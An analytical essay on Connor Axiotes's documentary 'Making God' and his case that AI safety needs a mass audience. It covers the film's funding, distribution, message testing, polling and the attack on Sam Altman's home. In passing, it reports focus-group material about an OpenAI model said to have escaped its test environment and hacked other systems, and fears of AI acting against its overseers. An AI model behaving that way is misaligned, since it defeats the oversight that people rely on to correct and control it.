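# Connor Axiotes's case for mass-audience media as a strategy for AI safety

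## Connor Axiotes and the film "Making God"

Connor Axiotes, a British former political communications adviser, is the executive producer of *Making God*, a feature-length documentary about the race to build artificial general intelligence. He and the director Mike Narouei have been making it since 2024. Axiotes belongs to the AI safety movement, a loose collection of researchers, campaigners and officials who try to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. He argues that technical research and expert policy work are not enough to prevent that harm, because the public also has to understand the risks early enough to press for better decisions. As of early December 2026 the film is unreleased, so its effect is not yet known.

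Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build it. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. A very capable system can still be badly aligned. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. People who fear AGI often fear both kinds of outcome, worrying that someone will use it to make a weapon and that a misaligned system will take control away from people altogether.

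### From Whitehall to a mass audience

Axiotes came to AI through politics. In an early biography on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, he gave his job as director of communications at the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. Before that he worked on a Prime Minister's campaign team and as a senior communications officer for a transport minister. On the film's Manifund fundraising page, *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*, he mentions a post as senior communications adviser to a cabinet minister (presumably the transport job) and media work for the then Prime Minister in 2024.

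Axiotes's early idea for making AI safer was elite policy work, which means influencing officials, legislators and advisers directly rather than through public opinion. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, he urged AI companies to build relationships with legislators and their closest advisers. He reasoned that if AI development became frightening, a company the government already knew would be better placed to ask the government for safety measures. He guessed that OpenAI had the best connections, and asked whether that was the company one would want shaping safety policy. But in another comment he said that the field had plenty of dense technical videos and blog posts and could use more material that would get an ordinary person's attention.

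Axiotes set out the insider approach most fully in *Tipping Point*, a discussion paper he wrote with Eddie Bolland for the Adam Smith Institute in September 2023, shortly before the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Tipping Point* makes eleven recommendations, an odd mixture that reflects its publisher. Some are familiar free-market policies with a new justification: lowering corporation tax to attract AI companies, and building on the green belt so that safety researchers would want to live in Britain.

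The safety proposals are more demanding. Axiotes and Bolland wanted governments to monitor the training runs of the largest models (the long computations that produce them), tracking what the models could do and how well aligned they were, and to require outside audits of the largest or riskiest runs. They wanted Britain to lead in creating an International Agency for AI, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to issue a statement on keeping AI disconnected from nuclear weapons facilities. Universities, which private laboratories were crowding out, would get public computing power for safety research, and the state would offer cash prizes for answers to open questions such as how to stop larger models from hallucinating (presenting made-up information as fact). They also proposed pathogen monitoring, bioengineering licences, and trials of a universal basic income or a negative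 income tax in case AI caused mass unemployment.

All of these are requests to people in power. The paper describes the public as workers who may lose their jobs and as young people who should study science. None of the requests depends on what voters think about AI or calls for them to act.

Axiotes turned from policy writing to filmmaking in March 2024, when, by his own accounts, pre-production on *Making God* began. That was within weeks of the last policy post in his newsletter, *Rules of the Game*, and before that year's election. Judging by the headlines, he had written there about basic income, third-party auditors and the British government's choice of "agile" regulation through 2023 and into February 2024. He then published nothing in the newsletter for thirteen months. The next post, on 24 March 2025, announced that shooting had begun, and three of the following four were also about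 the film.

He has also worked in AI safety at Conjecture, a research company whose messages he helped spread on social media, and at Apart Research, which runs and supports safety research. Conjecture's founder is a different Connor, the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who is not one of the makers of *Making God*. According to the podcast Modern CTO, Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI.

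### The film and the people in it

ControlAI is linked to the film through its director, Mike Narouei, who was ControlAI's creative director. He made short films there on AI risk that together drew more than 60 million views in nine months, though roughly half of the impressions for the biggest campaign came from paid advertising. He has also made commercials, a demonstration of deepfakes for the World Economic Forum at Davos, and a short explainer for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. *Making God* is his first documentary as director. An appeal for donations in autumn 2025 credited him with "long-form documentaries". When the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi asked which ones, Narouei replied on Manifund that an AI model they had used to edit the text had made the claim up.

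The film is for people who know little about AI beyond ChatGPT. It is meant to begin with recent advances, using animations to explain the technical parts, and then turn to the companies racing towards AGI, their executives, and the experts, politicians and ordinary citizens who are worried about the race. Axiotes names *Blackfish*, *Seaspiracy*, *The Social Dilemma* and *An Inconvenient Truth* as models. All four are documentaries made to change what viewers think or do about a public issue.

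Axiotes first pitched the film to donors as an "objective and truth-seeking" inquiry into whether people should feel worried or optimistic, although he said on the same page that he already thought companies were putting capabilities ahead of safety. By March 2026 he was calling it a film about people power, and about a technology that companies were developing with almost no democratic accountability. He also promised dark comedy. The later version is more pointed and probably easier to sell.

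The early interviews were mostly about law and activism. In spring 2025 Axiotes and Narouei interviewed Rose Chan Loui and Ellen Aprill, two specialists in non-profit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, about OpenAI's unusual origins as a charity. They filmed Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as she and her volunteers handed out leaflets in a San Francisco park. Axiotes reported that the passers-by mostly smiled and carried on with their day. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, spoke about the race between companies and between the United States and China, and a representative of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA spoke about deepfakes and lost jobs.

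The pair went on to interview better-known people. They interviewed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in New York that May, and by the autumn they had also filmed the philosopher Will MacAskill and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. In March 2026 Axiotes added Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligent AI, and the actor and writer Stephen Fry. It is less clear whether Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, took part. Axiotes announced in July 2025 that he had secured an interview with Bengio, but in the autumn Bengio was still on the list of people to film. Axiotes did not name him in March, though he said there were other participants he could not yet reveal.

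A separate documentary, *Machine God*, has a confusingly similar title. It is also a feature about AGI and existential risk, and was also in post-production in the second half of 2026. Its makers say in Manifund's *Machine God Documentary Film* that they particularly want to reach "elites and people in power", whereas *Making God* is meant for the general public.

### What it cost and how long it has taken

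For its first year, the production was two people with a camera. Between March 2024 and March 2025, they spent about $38,000, most of it from one backer, on equipment, research, legal costs and the move to San Francisco. In April 2025 they asked the public for money, and Axiotes (2025) posted the appeal, *Creating Making God*, on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work.

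The fundraising goal was £226,500, or $293,046. This included £87,000 for film crew, £41,000 for equipment, and £15,000 each for the director and the executive producer. The budget covered three months of work and left out editing, music and licensing news footage, which largely explains why the total later grew so much. Filming to the standard they wanted was also expensive. The New York shoot with Marcus, which used four cameras and had nine or ten people on set, cost just over $17,000. In a May 2025 reply to a donor, Axiotes estimated that he had about a third of the film and needed about $500,000 more to finish it, before marketing. That summer his appeal, *Making God*, stood at $198,624.

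In the autumn he opened a second appeal, for $327,500 of post-production costs. Trazzi, who thought parts of this budget were high, asked what the whole film would cost. Narouei said $1.4 million, including festivals and a sales campaign. The filmmakers had received $350,000 in donations and investment, private investors had promised another $400,000, and they still needed $650,000. He said a festival-only cut would have cost about half as much, but they were budgeting for a film that a distributor could show around the world.

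The funding gap closed within a year. On 13 March 2026 Axiotes reported on Manifund that they had "raised or secured" about $1.6 million, including philanthropic money, private commitments and finance from a co-producer. On 15 July he declared the film fully financed and closed the page to donations, but he did not give a final budget. Tail End Films, the production company he and Narouei had set up, was still seeking money to operate into 2027 and to develop more films about the dangers of new technology.

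The schedule has slipped by about a year. In autumn 2025, the plan was to finish filming by the end of October and editing by January 2026. By March 2026, the plan was to film through May and edit over the summer. In July, Axiotes was aiming for picture lock at the end of the year, after which the editor no longer changes the sequence of images. Long productions often run late, but a delay matters more for a film about AI than for one about orcas, because AI changes every few months.

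### From festival to streaming service

Axiotes is making the film first and looking for a buyer afterwards. The usual path starts at a film festival, where critics review the selected films and distributors see them. He hopes a subscription video service such as Netflix will then buy it. His first targets were Sundance, SXSW and Toronto, which by his figures accept between 1 and 3 percent of submissions. In March 2026, Sundance was still his main target, and he had added three documentary festivals, in Amsterdam, Toronto and Sheffield. He also wants a cinema release, partly for the ticket income.

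A good deal of the budget goes toward meeting buyers' legal and technical requirements. The producers have to clear music and archive footage permanently for every country and medium, insure against legal claims over the content, and deliver subtitles and separate sound tracks. A company created for the purpose, Making God Ltd, holds the rights and signs the contracts with investors, so that a streaming service can buy the film from a single owner and easily check that it holds the rights.

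If the film sells, investors get their money back in an agreed order and then receive a share of revenue. Donors get a credit but no money, although Narouei invited large donors to convert their gifts into investments of at least $10,000. The pair intend to sell the film for more than it cost. Buyers sometimes commit to a producer's next film as part of the deal, which is one reason Axiotes wants other projects ready by the time he negotiates.

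Axiotes's best asset is probably the film's co-producer, Insight Film, which joined by March 2026 and supplied three senior producers. Insight began in 1991 as a maker of foreign news films and has won two Emmys, a BAFTA and a Peabody. Its recent credits include *Scout's Honor* (2023) and *Apollo 13: Survival* (2024), both on Netflix. Screen UK lists Insight as one of two co-producing companies on *Apollo 13*, and the British Council says the film premiered at the Copenhagen documentary festival.

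It is less clear whether those films were sold the way *Making God* has to be, as a finished documentary offered to a streamer on the strength of a festival run. Insight Film's website described its producers as making feature documentaries "for Netflix" while the work was still under way, which suggests that Netflix was already the buyer before the films were finished. Insight's producers know what Netflix wants and whom to call, which is valuable, but it is not the same as having sold a finished film after a festival run.

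The latest news comes from Axiotes's comments on Manifund in late November 2026. He said that the film was in its final stages and would be finished early in 2027, and that he had submitted it to several of that year's major festivals. He reported no selection and no sale. Asked how likely a major streamer was to buy it, he said he could not give "an honest number" because so much depended on the finished film and the festivals, though he was growing more confident as it took shape. He listed a failure to sell among the risks to his company but said that its next two projects did not depend on a sale. He declined to discuss on a public page who might buy the film or whether talks were under way.

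## Why Axiotes thinks AI safety needs a mass audience

Good reviews and a festival run would not be enough for Axiotes, because his case for the film depends on how many people see it. Axiotes (2025) made that case in the April 2025 appeal. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. The leading AI companies are putting capabilities ahead of safety.
2. International cooperation on governing AI is breaking down.
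3. Technical alignment work might not succeed in time.
4. Most of the public does not know how fast AI is advancing or what the risks are.
5. People who did know might protest, contact their legislators or join a movement.
6. A film made for non-experts and shown on a large streaming service can tell them.

The April appeal only implied the fourth step. The filmmakers stated it outright that autumn in *Making God's Post-Production* on Manifund, where they called the public "mostly unaware" of the advances and their implications.

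Axiotes wants viewers to at least understand the risks better, and he hopes the film will move some of them to act. He hopes to create "an informed constituency" that can support responsible AI policies when governments face critical decisions. In April 2025, he expected those decisions within "the next 2-5 years", or between spring 2027 and spring 2030. On its current schedule, the film would probably reach home viewers after that period has begun.

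If viewers do write to their legislators, AI will become safer only if the legislators then do something useful, and the appeals do not say what. Unlike *Tipping Point*, the appeals ask only for "responsible AI development policies". That may be fine for a film, since few people want detailed policy proposals in a documentary, but somebody else will need to have a good bill ready when the public gets interested.

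Axiotes's thinking about failure has a similar gap. On the original Manifund page he listed three ways the project could fail: no festival accepts the film, no streamer wants it, or nobody agrees to an interview. He did not list millions of people watching it and then doing nothing. He planned to track viewing figures, surveys before and after viewing, press and policy discussions that cite the film, and polls on AI regulation. He could use these to judge whether he had met his minimum aim. But he did not plan to count letters, protesters or new members of campaign groups, so he would have trouble telling whether he had met his larger aim.

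The team's best evidence that a film can get people to act comes from Narouei's time at ControlAI. He says that one campaign there, *Your Identity Isn't Yours*, led to more than 3,000 letters to British MPs. But the campaign was heavily advertised, and a short online film with one request is an easier way to get letters than a feature film about the future of AI.

### From scaring people to people power

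Axiotes asked for more popular material on AI risk in a forum comment that probably dates from the winter of 2022–23, well before he had a film to make. He wrote that the field needed such material if it wanted to "scare people" about AI. He put "scare people" in quotation marks himself, perhaps to keep some distance from the phrase. He was less guarded about what he wanted, which was more "Holy Shit Imagine an AI That Does This!!" content.

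In comments from about the same period, alongside his advice to AI companies about legislators, he complained that effective altruists tinkered with existing rules and said too little about improving institutions. He seems to have believed in both approaches from the start, but in 2024 he changed which one he spent his time on.

His reasons have changed more. In April 2025 he saw the public as a backstop in case companies, governments and alignment researchers all failed. In March 2026 he added a democratic reason, writing that the public has a right to understand what companies are building "in their name". He also asked whether people who knew what was happening might demand something better.

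The democratic reason would hold even if researchers solved alignment tomorrow. A few companies would still be making decisions that affect everyone, and people could reasonably object to having no say. This argument also means the film has to achieve less to be worthwhile, since informing people is worth something even if no law changes. A donor who cares only about preventing extinction should probably give this reason little weight.

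### The case for experts and insiders

Axiotes wants public communication to supplement technical and policy work, not replace it. His argument depends on both, because an informed constituency needs policies to support, and alignment researchers have to use whatever time those policies give them. The disagreement is about where the next donation or the next year of someone's career should go.

The case for technical research is that it addresses the hazard directly. If a company does not know how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend, voters' concern will not give it a method. A cheap and reliable method might also spread without a political campaign, since companies generally want products that follow instructions.

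Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach* (2025), accepts that safe AGI will need technical research but doubts that it can catch up in time. He thinks market competition will keep companies from slowing down on their own, so only a mass movement can force governments to step in and give researchers more time. His advice is mainly for people who could not do useful technical work in the next three to five years, which probably includes a political communications adviser.

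Some of the history Wilson uses to support his case is shaky. He credits mass movements with the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963 and the Paris climate agreement of 2015. But two of the climate movements he names, Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion, began in 2018, after the Paris agreement. He also says that governments took decades to act on clear climate science, which is a discouraging precedent if there are only two to five years to act on AI.

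He also ran a small experiment in which he gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk and asked whether it had changed their views. The task took about three minutes. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, and 81 percent said they were more supportive of regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

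I would expect a more careful study to find a smaller effect.

Wilson had no control group, 20 of his readers were friends and family, and the answer scale offered three degrees of "more" and only one of "less". He also surveyed readers immediately after the reading, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the concern lasted.

Elite policy work is faster and more precise than mass media. A trusted adviser can ask a minister for a particular audit rule this week, whereas a documentary takes years to reach an audience. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in an online publication about AI, presents the commentator Anton Leicht's case against a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also worries that a movement will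 drop existential risk for more popular causes, such as stopping data centres or protecting children online.

A film that convinces people AGI is coming may also backfire by leading some of them to build it or invest in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought existential risk from AI to a wide readership, and it helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

*Machine God*, the documentary aimed at people in power, is closer to the insiders' strategy. Its makers want to cover more than job losses, and on their Manifund page they promise to explain ideas such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They have interviewed many of the field's best-known thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A film like that could matter if a few hundred of the right people watched it. But its makers list failing to sway public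 opinion among the most likely ways the project could fail, so they are not relying on elites alone.

The best reply to Leicht is that insiders face well-funded competition. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. If he is right, expert credibility without voters behind it may achieve little against that much money. Someone would still have to organise a film's audience into a constituency.

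### A small field that talks to itself

Others in AI safety share Axiotes's sense that the field is too closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, describes a small world in which researchers, funders and company staff often work in the same buildings, and sometimes live together or date. This closeness makes the work fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. But the insularity also means that a few ideas can dominate without much outside scrutiny, and that outsiders have less reason to trust the results.

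The essay only partly supports Axiotes. The problems it describes are mostly a lack of peer review and independent criticism, and a documentary provides neither. A film full of the field's favourite experts could spread the same groupthink to a bigger audience.

The shortage of advocates is closer to Axiotes's point. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group in Washington used staff pages and LinkedIn to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The count is rough, and he had a stake in the result, since most of the field's large donors had declined to fund his group. Including his group's ten staff, whom he left out, would lower the ratio to about three to one.

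Axiotes argues that a policy paper has no effect until somebody takes it to a politician, so writing more papers is a poor use of people when so few are available to do that. Some of the ignorance he met in Congress was basic; one office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

Axiotes most wants advocates who will talk to politicians. A documentary is less direct, because it has to persuade viewers, who have to persuade legislators, who have to change what companies do. By his reasoning, such indirect work is worthwhile only when it multiplies the efforts of a great many people. That is a good reason for him to insist on a large streaming service and to worry if he does not get one.

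AI safety also lacks people who can tell its story. Caleb, a commenter involved in grant decisions at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote under Axiotes's forum post that few others were taking on broad outreach about AI risk. He was speaking for himself and had reservations about the project. In spring 2026 a new non-profit made a similar complaint in Who Let The Docs Out's *Apply for an USD8k documentary film grant*, saying that the field had recruited top engineers and policy experts but not top storytellers. The non-profit was offering filmmakers $8,000 research grants to help fix that.

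### How the premises look in late 2026

Axiotes's claim that no other film was doing this job is now harder to defend. In 2025 he called an accessible documentary "neglected" because most existing ones assumed too much knowledge. Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc*, which features leading AI executives, researchers and critics, came out in 2026, and the news programme Democracy Now! interviewed him about it later that year. Axiotes seems to have adjusted his position, describing *Making God* in March 2026 as a worthwhile accompaniment to other media about AI.

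The filmmakers can still argue that most people have not heard the warnings. When Trazzi objected that Hinton had already made similar arguments in many widely seen interviews, Narouei replied that the general public had seen little of Hinton or Bengio, and rarely in a form that was both engaging and clear. This is plausible, since most people who watch a long interview about AI already care about the subject.

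The claim that international governance is "breaking down" now looks somewhat too strong. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and American. In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, without the United States or China. Later that month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year. Governments are paying more attention than the claim suggests, but they have not agreed on binding limits.

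The case for a film depends most on the premise about public awareness, and polls on that premise are mixed. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Yet 67 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, and 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Many people had apparently encountered the idea and carried on as usual, like the passers-by in Elmore's park.

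By spring 2026, American voters had a more negative net view of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, according to an NBC News poll reported by Transformer. This poll and the earlier survey asked different questions, so they cannot show whether opinion worsened, but Americans are evidently already uneasy about AI without seeing a documentary. Their unease is mostly about things other than existential risk, which came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic. Job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high.

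Someone can know that experts fear extinction and still worry more about paying the rent, so "unaware" is not quite the right word. More information may not change that person's priorities, and even people who share the fear may see nothing they can do about it. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task was to persuade people that they could make a difference. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew a couple of hundred people at most.

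Axiotes had noticed the gap in priorities by spring 2025. He wrote on the forum that ordinary people feel more at risk of losing their jobs than of the world ending. He planned to explain the threat to their jobs and to show how the same AI could help terrorists make biological weapons.

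## Would the message mislead or alarm people?

During an argument about honesty, Axiotes decided that the film would show both lost jobs and bioweapons. In April 2025, someone commented on the copy of the appeal that Axiotes had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking what the Long-Term Future Fund thought of the film. Caleb Parikh replied in a personal capacity. His Manifund profile says that he runs EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation.

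Parikh thought a good documentary about AI risk could be very valuable and a misleading one would do mild harm. He also thought it was easy to mislead people, and that a significant share of the AI safety movement's public communication already did. He particularly disliked messages that don't distinguish deepfakes from global catastrophic risks. A fake video and an engineered pandemic differ enormously in scale, and a viewer who hears about both in the same worried tone may take evidence for one as evidence for the other. He wanted campaigners to mention AI's benefits too, because he thought they often far outweigh the smaller harms.

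He also noted that organisations where team members had worked had run campaigns that seemed to him low in integrity, including some work on deepfakes and hostile mobile billboards around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. He did not know whether Axiotes or Narouei had taken part. He still liked the plan, calling it "probably pretty promising" overall, and thought some donors should be very excited about it and others wary.

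Axiotes called these comments fair. He promised that the film would cover both job losses and bioweapons but keep them distinct, and said that he and Narouei communicated differently from their former employers. He still thought ControlAI and Conjecture had done good work on the whole.

His reply answers the concern about deliberate conflation as far as a promise can. He did not say whether the film would cover AI's benefits, and he neither defended nor disowned the billboards. Narouei is connected to the disputed work by more than a shared employer. His Manifund biography says he filmed, produced and edited *Your Identity Isn't Yours* at ControlAI, and the title suggests the film is about deepfakes.

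Axiotes's promise to show that "the same AI" could take jobs and help terrorists also needs care. One system might well do both, but showing that it can do an accountant's work does not prove that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Even if the narrator keeps the two dangers separate, an editor could still conflate them by cutting from a laid-off worker to a hazmat suit.

Another commenter was more relaxed about deepfakes, because the subject might attract allies. Parikh did not object to broad coalitions, or to small harms appearing in the film. He wanted the filmmakers to be open about their motives.

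### The message people like least

That openness could reduce the film's audience if talk of extinction puts people off. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it does. They say reminders of death make people defensive, so people dismiss the message to protect their existing view of the world. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

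Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They think it did so because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a frightening film can work when viewers can picture the danger, and a good director can help them do that.

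The team then tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The team wanted to find which messages would lead people to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops respondents from rating everything as very important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. The team weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

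Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, although much of the poor score for mental health came from one odd message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

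Existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it performed worst "across all demographics", but it did slightly better in their detailed results, ranking last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A MaxDiff score reflects how often people prefer a message to its rivals, so a score of zero means that they pick it as best about as often as they pick it as worst. One theme has to finish last even if all six work. The test does not provide an effect size in the usual sense, such as how many more people would sign a petition after reading a message. It had no control group and did not record whether anyone acted. A sentence on a screen is also a poor stand-in for a feature film with characters and jokes.

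Even the result for jobs is less useful to campaigners than it looks. In the team's focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A film that alarmed viewers about AI could therefore lead them to change careers rather than seek political action.

Some evidence also suggests that frightening messages do not make people stop paying attention. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful appeal raised people's estimate of the risk from AI more than a hopeful one did, and both made people more likely to seek information and discuss the subject. The hopeful appeal increased support for regulation more, partly because it made people think regulation could work. The fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

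The message test still leaves Axiotes with a difficult choice about whether to focus on job losses. They may hold an audience's attention, but a policy that protects jobs may do nothing to keep a misaligned system under control. A commenter on Transformer's essay about a popular movement made this objection, arguing that an AI acting against its overseers is not an extension of job displacement. Voters worried about work could be satisfied with retraining grants alone.

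Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will produce rules that also cover catastrophic ones. Outrage about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, for example, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that it could lead only to an age limit on chatbots.

In *Tipping Point*, Axiotes had already asked for outside audits, a policy that would suit both kinds of worry. If the film never mentions it, viewers are unlikely to think of it themselves.

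The order in which a film presents the dangers may help. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August 2026 in which participants used dials to register their reactions to messages. The story that worked with conservative and liberal men and women started with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophes that people might cause. Axiotes's progression from lost jobs to bioweapons is similar. But the dials record immediate reactions, which are weak evidence of what people will do a week later.

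### Keeping both parties

Another commenter on the Transformer essay warned that AI safety will lose conservatives if it becomes one more cause of the activist left, and that a purely left-wing movement will not sway a right-wing administration. The commenter thought populist conservatives could come to dread both permanent mass unemployment and human extinction if campaigners used conservatives' own language and appealed to their priorities.

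The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on a June poll, describes partisan differences over AI as negligible, so for now there is little division to overcome. Voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. The pollsters presented most policy options with the strongest objection to each, so respondents were not simply agreeing with anything that sounded safe. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points for the whole sample and would be larger for each party, so the poll could have missed a modest gap between parties.

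A poll also cannot show whether the agreement would last after a famous film took up the issue. A former Democratic vice-president presented *An Inconvenient Truth*, one of Axiotes's models. *Making God* has footage of activists in a San Francisco park, an interview with a union representative and a new theme of people power. Some conservatives may decide early on that the film is not for them. The section on bioweapons may appeal to them more, judging by how Trump voters responded to messages about weapons of mass destruction.

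### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious worry is that a frightened viewer will hurt someone. On 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The bomb set a gate on fire but injured nobody, according to Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), an Associated Press report. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. He was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction".

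Transformer reported that the document listed the names and home addresses of AI executives. Prosecutors also described such a list, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). By July, Moreno-Gama faced federal and local charges, including attempted murder, and had pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

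San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The concern is that someone who is convinced that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that violence against them is justified.

People within the movement have sometimes encouraged this kind of thinking. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. In spring 2025, Axiotes hoped to interview him, according to an update on Manifund.

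Campaigners reply that peaceful movements make violence less likely. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack "unequivocally". Moreno-Gama had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. It argued that without organised movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Transformer's essay adds that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

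The climate comparison is the better argument because it covers many years and many frightened people. The comparison is imperfect because few climate campaigners say that everyone could be dead within a few years. PauseAI has an obvious interest in its own argument, and if Moreno-Gama is guilty, access to a peaceful community did not stop him. A single case involving possible psychosis cannot settle whether talk of extinction causes violence.

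PauseAI's argument also suits a campaign group better than a film. PauseAI's moderators could at least warn a member who worried them. Nobody will monitor people who watch *Making God* alone, so the film would need to give them a peaceful way to act.

Leaving out extinction would not remove the danger either. Transformer found that most of the people applauding the attack online were outside the AI safety movement, and the journalist Brian Merchant linked their reaction to anger at unaccountable billionaires. The film's newer theme of companies without democratic accountability is closer to that anger than its original subject was.

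### Flattering the industry

Some documentary makers have the opposite complaint. In *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026* (2026), a column in *Documentary* magazine, anlen and Cizek say that many recent films feed the AI industry's mythologies instead of debunking them. A film that presents AI as almost supernaturally powerful can make the companies building it look more important, even when everyone on screen is horrified.

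Four of their nine warning signs are gimmicks that *Making God* does not appear to use: a script written entirely by AI, a new father pondering the nature of intelligence, an AI reconstruction of a beloved cultural figure's wisdom, and a reality-show game about saving the world. Three more can't be checked until the film is finished: AI-generated dream sequences, constant talk of genies and Pandora's box, and an ending that asks what makes us human.

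The other two flags fit the film to some degree. One is a former tech giant who now regrets everything. Many people would describe Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI, in similar terms. The other is a film made by, or almost exclusively featuring, white men who all know each other. The director and executive producer of *Making God* are both men, as are the most famous interviewees they have announced. But they have also interviewed Chan Loui, Aprill, Elmore and the woman from the actors' union, so this flag applies more to the publicity than to the footage.

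The title, *Making God*, may be a bigger problem than any of the nine. Axiotes presumably means it as an accusation, but it would also make a very good advertisement for an AI company. On Manifund he has called AI "the most consequential technology in human history", which is much how AI companies would describe it.

He can reasonably reply that this may be true, but that a film cannot warn people about a powerful technology while pretending it is weak. The interviews with the two non-profit lawyers are probably his best protection against myth-making, because it is hard to see a company as godlike when a lawyer is explaining its corporate structure. Chan Loui talked about Altman's firing and the hopes and worries surrounding OpenAI's board.

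## Can a documentary reach millions and change what they do?

In 2025 Axiotes and Narouei estimated on Manifund how many people would watch *Making God* if a service such as Netflix, Amazon Prime or Apple TV+ bought it. They started from 200 million subscribers across the three services and assumed that 4 to 12.5 percent would watch. The table adds the cost per viewer if the film costs the $1.6 million they had raised or secured by March 2026.

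| Scenario | Viewers | Share of subscribers | Cost per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 8 million | 4% | 20 cents |
| Moderate | 15 million | 7.5% | 11 cents |
| Optimistic | 25 million | 12.5% | 6 cents |

Twenty cents per viewer is a very low cost for a feature film's worth of attention, but all three scenarios assume a sale, and the filmmakers put acceptance rates at their target festivals at 1 to 3 percent. Those rates cover all submissions, so a film with Geoffrey Hinton in it and an experienced co-producer should have better odds. If the chance of a sale is one in four, the conservative scenario gives an average of 2 million viewers at 80 cents each, though a sale would also return some of the money.

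Elsewhere in the pitch, the pair wrote that success would leave "hundreds of millions" of subscribers better informed. That is roughly the number of people who could watch the documentary, and at least eight times the pair's own optimistic estimate of its audience.

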